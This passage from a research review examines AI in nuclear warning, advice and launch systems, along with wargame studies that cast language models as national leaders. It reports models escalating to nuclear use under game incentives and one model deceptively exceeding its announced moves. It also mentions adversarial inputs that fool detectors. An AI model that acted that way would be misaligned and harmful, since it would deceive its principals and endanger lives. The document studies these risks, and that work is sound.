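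Tracing an escalation to AI would be even harder. An investigator would need to know what the software recommended, what officers would have done without it, and how the enemy interpreted the result. Governments keep most of this secret, so the absence of a well-documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

The wars in Gaza and Iran could not have tested the main claims. Neither Hamas nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and neither had autonomous forces comparable to those of its opponents. Altmann and Sauer's condition for a runaway battle is that both sides have such forces. When Johnson wrote in 2024, no two nuclear powers had fought a war with AI-enabled weapons.

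India and Pakistan came closer to such a war in May 2025, when they fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and large numbers of drones. On the last day an Indian missile hit Nur Khan air base, which lies near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India could regard the base as an ordinary military target, while Pakistani officers had reason to wonder whether their nuclear command would be next. Acton had described this ambiguity, which did not require AI. Foreign officials still had hours to telephone both governments before the ceasefire, far longer than they would have had in the swarm battle that Altmann and Sauer imagined.

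## Since 2018: AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

More time helps leaders only if their information is right and their orders get through. The third warning in the early literature on AI was about the systems that provide that information and carry those orders, where many writers feared that machines would replace people. Writers often treat four uses of AI as one: detecting an attack, advising leaders, transmitting or triggering a launch order, and steering nuclear weapons that have no crew. These uses fail in different ways. For example, an officer who doubts an alarm can ask for a second opinion, but nobody is aboard a crewless bomber to notice that an order looks wrong.

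Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green mostly kept these uses apart in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They drew on the always/never dilemma, which is that a nuclear force must always fire when its leaders order it to and must never fire otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Automation can sharpen the dilemma. A faster launch procedure makes a real order more likely to get through, but leaves fewer steps at which someone could stop a mistaken one.

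### Detecting an attack

Computers have filtered warning data since the early Cold War, mostly by applying rules that engineers wrote. A machine-learning program instead finds patterns in examples, so it might recognise a launch sooner, or be less likely to mistake sunlight on clouds for a missile, the error that Petrov caught in 1983. Missile tests and space launches provide some of the examples it needs, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Designers would have to simulate one, and the program would learn their assumptions about how the enemy would attack.

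Predicting an attack before any missile leaves the ground is harder still. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out that a country preparing to strike first may look just like one preparing to retaliate because it fears an attack. A program that searches for unusual activity could detect a change but not the reason for it.

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. In this invented example, 1 in every 100,000 suspicious events (a flash, a burst of heat, an odd radar echo) is a real attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but gives false alarms for 0.1 per cent of the other events. The table shows the results over 10 million events, first with these figures and then with one assumption changed at a time.

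| Case | Real attacks | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfires on 0.1% of other events | 100 | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Misfires on 0.001% of other events | 100 | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |
| Misfires on 0.1%, but attacks are 100 times as common | 10,000 | 9,900 | about 10,000 | about 50% |

If a detector produces a hundredth as many false alarms, each alarm is about as likely to be right as wrong. Without that improvement, leaders would still give an alarm the same odds if they decided, in a crisis, that an attack had become 100 times as likely. They can't use the detector to check that belief.

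A misfire rate of 0.001 per cent is also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, testers would have to run about 300,000 harmless events through the detector without a false alarm. They could simulate that many, but the test would then measure only how well the detector handles simulated events.

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which draws on work by the China specialist Lora Saalman, American officials worry first about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack because they doubt that their warning system would detect a sudden disarming strike. A government more worried about missing an attack would want a more sensitive detector. If, in the example, raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent also raised the misfire rate to 1 per cent, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

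An enemy can try to cause either error. Researchers showed in the 2010s that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misidentify it with high confidence. An attacker who learned of such a weakness could hide a launch or fake one. Johnson warned in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that the program and its operator might both fail to detect the change.

Horowitz and his co-authors suggest that warning displays should show what the sensor measured, which would be an easy change to make. The screens in Petrov's bunker displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. With the measurement itself on the screen, the officer would need a little longer to interpret it, but would be less likely to take the computer's conclusion for a fact.

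### Advising leaders

By the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and determine when Soviet leaders would need to launch a nuclear first strike. The program depended on reports from intelligence officers, who tended to send what they thought Moscow already believed, so its assessments seemed to confirm the leaders' existing views. In 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, because it feared the exercise was cover for an attack.

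The fault was in the data, so a modern machine-learning program could repeat it. But Soviet leaders had many other reasons to be afraid that year, and nobody has established how much VRYAN added to their fear.

Johnson focused on AI as an adviser to commanders. He thought it unlikely that they would knowingly hand nuclear weapons over to machines. He expected them to adopt AI to support their judgment, which it would then gradually replace. Like Geist and Lohn, he thought officers would come to trust a program that succeeded in war games. He added that they might defer to it as they would to a superior, and check its work less carefully, as people do when they share a task with a group.

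Keeping a human in the loop would not necessarily prevent this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, although a person made the final decision on each shot. Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question.

Johnson also worried that a program pursuing fixed goals would detect a government's threats but miss its offers to compromise. Governments in a crisis often make both at once, for instance by moving bombers forward while privately offering terms. Confident predictions might also embolden leaders by removing the uncertainty that had made them careful.

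His points about people are more persuasive than his points about machines. He was writing before language models could discuss a diplomatic message at length, and his picture of a program that can only pursue fixed goals is now dated. A model's fluent interpretation may still be wrong, and officers may accept it more easily than a number alone.

Failing to connect pieces of information can be as dangerous as bad advice. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) recalls the case of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. American intelligence photographed it in 1962 at a northern naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and again later as it unloaded in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. By then, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that Soviet warheads were there. Software that flagged the ship's two stops could have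 changed the commanders' view of the risk, and an analyst could have checked the match by looking at the photographs.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in technology and security, examined the costs and benefits of using AI with nuclear weapons in a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. The same year Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued for selective use in an article for the Arms Control Association. He favoured AI for designing warheads, keeping weapons safe and doing scientific research, where people have time to check the results. He thought that speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing the human role in them would probably do more harm than good.

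Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command. He was more concerned about programs outside it that could still influence its decisions. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of troop movements for an intelligence estimate, which then goes into a briefing for the president. If the model left out an important doubt, nobody at the briefing may know that AI was involved. A second program that uses the summary could make the error worse.

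He therefore wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule would take little effort to follow and would be useful while such cases are uncommon. It will be less useful once AI is part of ordinary office software, because every document will carry the label and readers will stop treating it as a warning. Officials would then need to record what the program did and who checked the output.

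### Reading Russian signals

A program's advice about an opponent's intentions also depends on how its designers understand deterrence. According to Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), Russian and Western governments mean different things by it. In English, deterrence is mainly a threat to respond. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It includes acting first to hold an opponent back, and it covers conventional weapons, information campaigns and nuclear signals as parts of one continuous effort. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy statement also aims to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

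This could make a large difference to a program's estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the estimate is 1 per cent when Russia sends its mobile launchers out of their bases. If the designers assumed that Russia is ten times as likely to do this when it plans to attack as when it does not, the estimate rises to about 9 per cent. But if Russia is just as likely to do it as a warning, with no plan to attack, the estimate should stay at 1 per cent. More computing power would not correct the designers' assumption. The program could work as they intended and still mislead its users, which is why Zatsepina concentrates on inadvertent escalation rather than malfunctions.

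She also describes "reflexive control", a Russian military concept of shaping what an opponent perceives so that it chooses what Russia wants. An AI adviser that draws on public reports and intercepted messages would give such a campaign a new target.

Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claims about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making. Human analysts already misread Russia by assuming that its officers think as they do. AI might make this worse, because offices that use the same program may all receive the same mistaken reading and take it for agreement, where human analysts might have disagreed. Her contrast between Russian ambiguity and Western openness is too simple, because the United States and France also decline to say exactly when they would use nuclear weapons.

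### Sending and triggering launch orders

Automation of launch orders is also old. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes an American network, in service from 1968, that could deliver launch messages even if an attack destroyed the command centres, once a person had activated it. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but either could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. A Russian missile launched without a flight plan would reportedly revert to its wartime target automatically, so the change offers little protection against an accidental launch.

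AI could improve these networks by routing messages around damaged links, and drones could carry radio relays if satellites failed. Such uses support human control because they help a leader's decision reach the forces that must carry it out, whereas a system that decides whether to fire would replace the leader's decision.

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed something similar in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They wrote that new Russian and Chinese weapons might leave a president no time to act. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, choose the response that fitted it and direct American forces to carry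 it out. They noted that this would go further than Perimeter because the AI would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

The proposal drew a strong reaction. In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) summarized it as giving AI control over the launch button. That summary is fair, although Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than the headlines suggested. They listed three alternatives: a force better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and new missiles near Russia and China that would leave those governments equally short of time. They admitted that AI could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way it had learned Go. Their main concern, they wrote, was that existing plans ignored the shrinking time for decisions.

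O'Brien replied the next month that the time had not shrunk much. Russia's new hypersonic glider is harder to track than an ordinary ICBM but slower over a long route, so it gives the president more warning. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but they could have done so during the Cold War too. Because the United States always has missile submarines at sea, destroying the capital and the missile silos would not prevent retaliation.

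O'Brien also doubted that AI could handle such a decision. A program playing Go has complete and accurate information about the board, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and then begin to destroy them. A program that struggles with incomplete data would therefore perform worst when it was most needed. He preferred mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters aboard submarines telling captains what to do if the government no longer exists.

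O'Brien's case is much stronger for the United States. Lowther and McGiffin objected to waiting out a first strike partly because many Americans would die, but many would also die under automatic retaliation, since launching American missiles sooner would not stop the incoming ones. Their argument would be stronger for a country with a few land-based missiles and no submarines that could hide, because it might have to launch quickly or lose its whole arsenal.

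The more general case for automation, as Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz describe it in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), is that an enemy who is certain of retaliation will not attack. But the enemy has to believe that the system will retaliate, and nobody can see from outside what software will do. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green compare the problem to the game of Chicken, in which a driver can frighten the other by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but only if the other driver sees it. If a state automated its launches but could not prove it, it would give up flexibility without gaining any deterrence. Publishing the code might convince an opponent, but it would also help the opponent find ways to defeat the system.

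An automatic launcher would be an obvious target for cyberattack by intruders trying to cause a launch or block one. Even an intruder who only wanted to spy could do harm. Acton and his colleagues had warned that the owner might suspect sabotage, and Johnson thought the owner might then put its forces on alert. Disconnecting the network from the internet helps but does not make it safe, because malicious code can arrive with maintenance software. Ordinary bugs can do similar damage. In 2007, a software error caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line.

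AI can also help defend these networks, for instance by spotting unusual activity faster than a person could. This is a good reason to use it, but the defensive program needs access to the networks it protects and becomes another target.

### Nuclear weapons without crews

A crewless bomber or submarine could carry nuclear weapons on patrol for days before anyone decided to use them. Missiles have always flown without crews too, but a person decides to use them before launch.

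The main attraction of drones is their endurance. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while some drones have stayed up for 80. Aircraft already in the air are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so a country with few weapons might feel safer and have less reason to fire early.

The owner of a crewless nuclear bomber might lose control of it. If the radio link fails, the aircraft has to follow instructions written beforehand. Telling it to return home is the safest choice, but an enemy could then send the bombers home by jamming their radios. An enemy might also capture one, as Iran captured an American stealth drone that came down there in 2011. Robin Rand, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he wanted a person aboard the new B-21, especially when it carried nuclear weapons.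 A Russian general had suggested in 2012 that Russia might have a crewless nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

Russia's Poseidon, the underwater drone that Russian television had revealed under the name Status-6, is the most advanced project of this kind. President Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018, and in October 2025 he announced a test in which it ran on its own nuclear reactor. Russia presents it as a way around American missile defences.

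At its reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, and more than 10 hours even from near Bermuda. The two governments might agree to stop fighting before it arrived. Recalling it underwater would be difficult, and any receiver that could accept a recall order might also accept a forged one.

This may have little to do with AI. Despite the Russian press reports about AI, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected Poseidon to follow a simple, fairly direct route. In 2019, Horowitz and his co-authors found no evidence that it could choose its own targets. They also thought its effect on nuclear stability would be small, since it can threaten ports and coastal cities but not missile silos or command centres far inland. Poseidon is slow and difficult to recall, which would be dangerous even with the simplest autopilot.

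### Overconfidence, distrust and experience

By 2026, the literature contained plausible arguments both that AI would make nuclear command more dangerous and that AI would make it safer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposed that each could be right at different times.

Horowitz divides the life of a technology into three periods. At first, people think it works better than it does, and automation bias is at its worst. After some failures, they trust it too little, even though it has improved. He compares this to Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. In this period, officers in a warning centre might ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. Finally, with experience, people's expectations come to match the technology's performance, which he calls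 calibration.

Horowitz thinks the worst combination is enough enthusiasm to put a program into service and too little progress to make it reliable. Very slow progress would be safer because nobody would want to use the program. Very fast progress would also be safer because the program's faults would soon disappear. He allows that some technologies skip the early excitement, and that a little unjustified distrust could protect against automation bias.

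He combines this with a claim he and his co-authors had made in 2019, that confidence in a second-strike capability makes states less likely to use AI dangerously. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as less secure countries that might be tempted to automate.

Calibration is the doubtful part of the theory. People learn how far to trust a calculator because they can check its answers. Officers in a warning centre may see thousands of harmless events but never an attack. They can learn how often the program raises a false alarm in peacetime, but not how often it would miss a real attack or how it would behave if an enemy tried to fool it. The 2019 paper had itself warned that good peacetime performance could lead leaders to trust a system too much. Officers might therefore believe they had reached the third period when they were still in the first.

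Researchers could test Horowitz's three periods by following the same users for years and comparing their trust in a program with its measured accuracy. He would be wrong if experienced users generally remained as overconfident as beginners. He allows exceptions, so a single case would not prove him wrong.

The claim about insecure states needs a different test. Analysts would have to judge how confident each nuclear state is in its forces before looking at what it has automated. If the confident states automated warning or launch first, or the worried ones consistently refused to, the claim would fail. The order matters in a case like Russia, which has missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, yet also has Perimeter and Poseidon. Horowitz explains Russia's interest in crewless weapons by its weakness in conventional forces, and fear of American missile defences is another possible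 reason. But an analyst who inferred from Poseidon that Moscow lacked confidence, and then used that lack of confidence to explain Poseidon, would make the theory impossible to refute.

North Korea fits Horowitz's prediction better. A law it adopted in 2022 calls for an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law does not mention AI. The country also has very little early-warning equipment to automate, so its poverty may hide the effect he predicts. China is weaker evidence for the prediction. Johnson thought it might be tempted for similar reasons, but he found no sign that Beijing had delegated launch authority or put AI into its nuclear command.

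### Which arguments assume that militaries give up control

Horowitz also objects that many arguments about AI and nuclear danger depend on governments acting against an obvious interest. Leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, and he adds that militaries "want their systems to work". Neither seems to have a reason to remove the officers from a warning centre, let a program start a nuclear war or send nuclear weapons on patrol in an aircraft they might lose.

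The objection is strong against any forecast that technology alone would lead states to do these things. But governments have loosened control out of fear before, as when Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union built Perimeter. The argument for automated launch therefore makes sense for a frightened government. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green limited the argument to such governments from the start. Lowther and McGiffin recommended automated launch for the United States, one of the countries that needed it least.

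A dictator may fear that his officers will disobey him or use their weapons in a coup. Automation would reduce the number of people who have to cooperate in a launch, so it might give him more control and his armed forces less. Johnson and Horowitz both expect authoritarian governments to be more willing to take risks with AI for this reason, although a dictator would still have to trust the engineers who wrote the software.

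The arguments about automation bias, false data and cyberattack apply even if officers adopt a useful program, test it carefully and intend to make every decision themselves. Johnson's warning about support tools and Shanahan's about AI in neighbouring systems are more credible than the fear of a machine that launches by itself, because neither assumes that anyone wants to give up control. A rule that a person must approve every launch would prohibit automatic launches, but it would do little to prevent a president from approving one in good faith because of a mistaken assessment.

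## Since 2020: experiments with people and language models

From about 2020, researchers began to test whether officers would defer to a program and whether leaders would give way to an automated threat. Some put people into invented crises. Others gave the leaders' roles to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

### Wargames and a test of trust

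RAND ran an early game of this kind, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players commanded autonomous weapons in a future crisis in East Asia. They could decide how much freedom to give their machines, and some gave them more to show resolve. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players had not intended. The result resembles Altmann and Sauer's runaway battle, except that here governments had loosened their control on purpose.

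The game was also relevant to Leys's story about robots replacing American soldiers in Korea. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, as Schelling's reasoning about garrisons implies. But they also thought an ally might not see replacing soldiers with robots as a weaker commitment, as Leys had feared it would. RAND had no matching game without autonomous weapons, so its result shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it would operate.

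The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, later ran wargames as an experiment, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security and received different information about the other side's AI. The balance of AI capabilities seemed unlikely to change their estimate of the risk of escalation. This counts against the idea that a rival's AI would be frightening in itself, though a short game cannot reproduce what a government might feel after watching a rival's programme for years.

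Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), published in the peer-reviewed *International Studies Quarterly*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or a program. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

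The survey supports the early warnings about automation bias, though the bias varied with the user. If the pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could make them worse judges of it than no introduction. The order in the survey's findings also differs from Horowitz's later theory, in which overconfidence comes before distrust, but the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow them as they learned. Its respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake. A duty officer follows procedures, consults colleagues and answers to a commander, and any of these could weaken or strengthen the bias.

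### Threats backed by a machine

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a different danger, that a government might automate its nuclear weapons to win concessions. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike on any NATO country that helps. Carrying out the threat could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia, so British leaders have good reason to doubt that Russia would do it.

Schelling's solution to this problem was a threat that leaves something to chance. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and his frightened partner may then give in. An automatic launcher takes the idea further because, once it is running, it launches when the other side crosses the line, regardless of the consequences, and no leader has to make the suicidal choice.

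A small calculation shows why this might work even if the target doubts the machine. Let S be what the target loses by giving in, N what it would lose in a nuclear strike, and p its estimate of the chance that resistance will bring one. Giving in looks better when

p × N > S, or p > S/N.

With invented values of 10 for S and 1,000 for N, the threshold is 1 per cent. If London puts the chance of a strike at 0.5 per cent while people control the launch, it resists. If automation raises that estimate to 2 per cent, it gives in, even though it still thinks a strike is very unlikely.

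In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the argument on more than 100 British members of parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, followed by a Russian threat that was vague for some, explicit but under human control for others, and explicit and automated for the rest. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would strike if NATO crossed its line, and made MPs nine points more likely to support backing down.

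The two results are hard to reconcile because MPs did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have made the same best guess about the risk but felt less sure of it. The nine-point difference could also be due to chance. The margin of error for comparing yes-or-no answers from two groups of 50 people is about 20 points, so a difference of nine in a sample this small needs repeating.

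The experiment also told respondents that Russia had an automatic system, so it did not test how a real government, which would have good reason to bluff, could prove that it had one. Automation also had drawbacks for the side making the threat. Members of the public who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous, supported more military spending and were less willing to disarm than those who read the vague one. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear use. Their evidence makes it more plausible that a government would be tempted to do so, especially if it were losing a conventional war, but the effect they found is modest.

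### Language models as national leaders

Language models made it practical to simulate a crisis hundreds of times. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several commercial models in charge of invented countries. The models escalated in ways that the researchers could not predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players for comparison, although Discover Magazine took the results to suggest that AI was more likely than people to choose the nuclear option. A policy brief on the work from Stanford University's HAI institute cites an earlier hint of the same problem, a 2021 study that found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

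That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The simulation offered no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and telling a model that its players were pacifists or sociopaths made little difference to its choices.

Payne's 2018 article predicted that machines would judge risk differently from people, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) tested the idea. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One state had 1,944 warheads and better technology, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

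On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and tactical nuclear strikes to an attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it more severe, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

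| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of tactical use | Reached the level of threats to cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The win figures exclude games in which a model played itself. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, and in 16 at least one reached the level of threatening cities. Nuclear weapons may have exploded in fewer than 20 games, because two of the actions above a tactical strike are threats.

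Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. When the models de-escalated, they did so only by reducing the violence.

GPT-5.2 changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost to every other model it met. When a game had to end after 12 to 20 turns, it escalated to tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight games. In one game against Gemini, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On turn 19, facing defeat, it chose several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, but an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

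GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in one other game. The paper's main text describes both cases as accidental, but some of its footnotes describe both as deliberate. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been briefed that the enemy was about to strike.

Claude's deception followed a more regular pattern. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once it was using or threatening nuclear weapons, it usually did more than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt.

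Opponents de-escalated only about a quarter of the time after a move at the nuclear level, so nuclear threats rarely worked. Credibility did not guarantee calm either, because a reputation for keeping commitments makes a crisis safer only if those commitments are cautious. Two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

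### Why the models escalated

The game's rules may explain much of this behaviour. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity. A side that gained enough territory won outright, and when a deadline arrived, the side with more territory won. Conceding could therefore only lose territory. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but mutual destruction ended the game only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. A model that learned from earlier turns had good reason to escalate.

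Some of the briefings pushed in the same direction. The one for the first-strike crisis said that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In terms of Ellsberg's critical risk, it put q, the chance of being attacked, close to 1 and made striking first far less damaging than striking second. A model that believed the briefing would have had little reason not to strike first. Claude was sceptical, noting that the intelligence had significant gaps, and began by sending its forces back to their starting positions.

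Counting by game also makes a rare choice look common. If each side had a 5 per cent chance of reaching the nuclear level on any turn, about 80 per cent of 16-turn games would reach it at least once.

In *Shall we play a game?*, a short account for his university, Payne (2026) adds that the models had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be. That makes their readiness to threaten it more striking, but the reminders carried no penalty in the scoring. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings. He also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because some of the deadline games also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime.

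Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. On this view, the training made the model reluctant to escalate but did not forbid it, so the model escalated when it faced certain defeat. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point instead to the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also tend to publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

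League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, offer a third explanation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims and described their moves freely, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game became nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and the setting differed from Payne's in two ways, so they could not tell whether the stated aim or the free choice of moves mattered more.

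Other simulations have also ended less violently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was the most common result. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, every contest between different models had a winner.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models an explicit incentive to recommend a nuclear launch. The models advised a nuclear-armed country whose rival had only conventional forces. Launching would always win, because it would destroy the rival without any risk of retaliation, and the instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was certain to win without it.

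Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily, and its decision depended on the language used. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then told it which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English had by itself more than doubled the rate from 40 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but no one outside the companies can check this against the training data.

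### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios with no winner. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to governments. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team produced 9,514 prompts by putting different countries into these scenarios and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 responses.

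In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of responses recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's nationality does not explain the gap. Nearly all these responses recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

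GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's games, Touchent's test and this benchmark, which shows how much depends on the setting:

| Setting | Incentive | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis game without a deadline | Territory goes to the side that escalates more | Reached the level of tactical use in 17% of games |
| Crisis game with a deadline | The same, and whoever is ahead at the end wins | Reached that level in every game |
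| Single decision against a rival with no nuclear weapons | Launching always wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Single decision in the benchmark | None stated | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation responses |

The rows count different things, so the differences between them aren't meaningful. A headline writer could cite almost any number between 2 and 100 per cent for how readily GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons.

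The models in the benchmark also gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time, from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is less erratic than it sounds, because a model that gives its usual answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times running in only about 44 per cent of cases (0.85 to the fifth power). The more serious problem is that on 24 per cent of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency is not proof of caution.

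The models' responses depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of responses for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of sampled responses for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Still, a model that applies a country's public doctrine may be repeating the exaggerated resolve that Panda and Reddie describe.

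Adding pressure to the wording had less effect. The team added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed clearly.

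A model's behaviour in a crisis also did not predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused arms control more often than most. GLM and Gemini refused it about 70 per cent of the time. The question format may explain some of these refusals. When Jensen and colleagues reran a few arms control prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed cooperation with conditions, as real negotiators often do.

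Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) advises against using the benchmark's results to rank models for nuclear work. The benchmark has no correct answers, and no human experts answered the same questions. Experts might also disagree with one another, or with their own answers from a month earlier.

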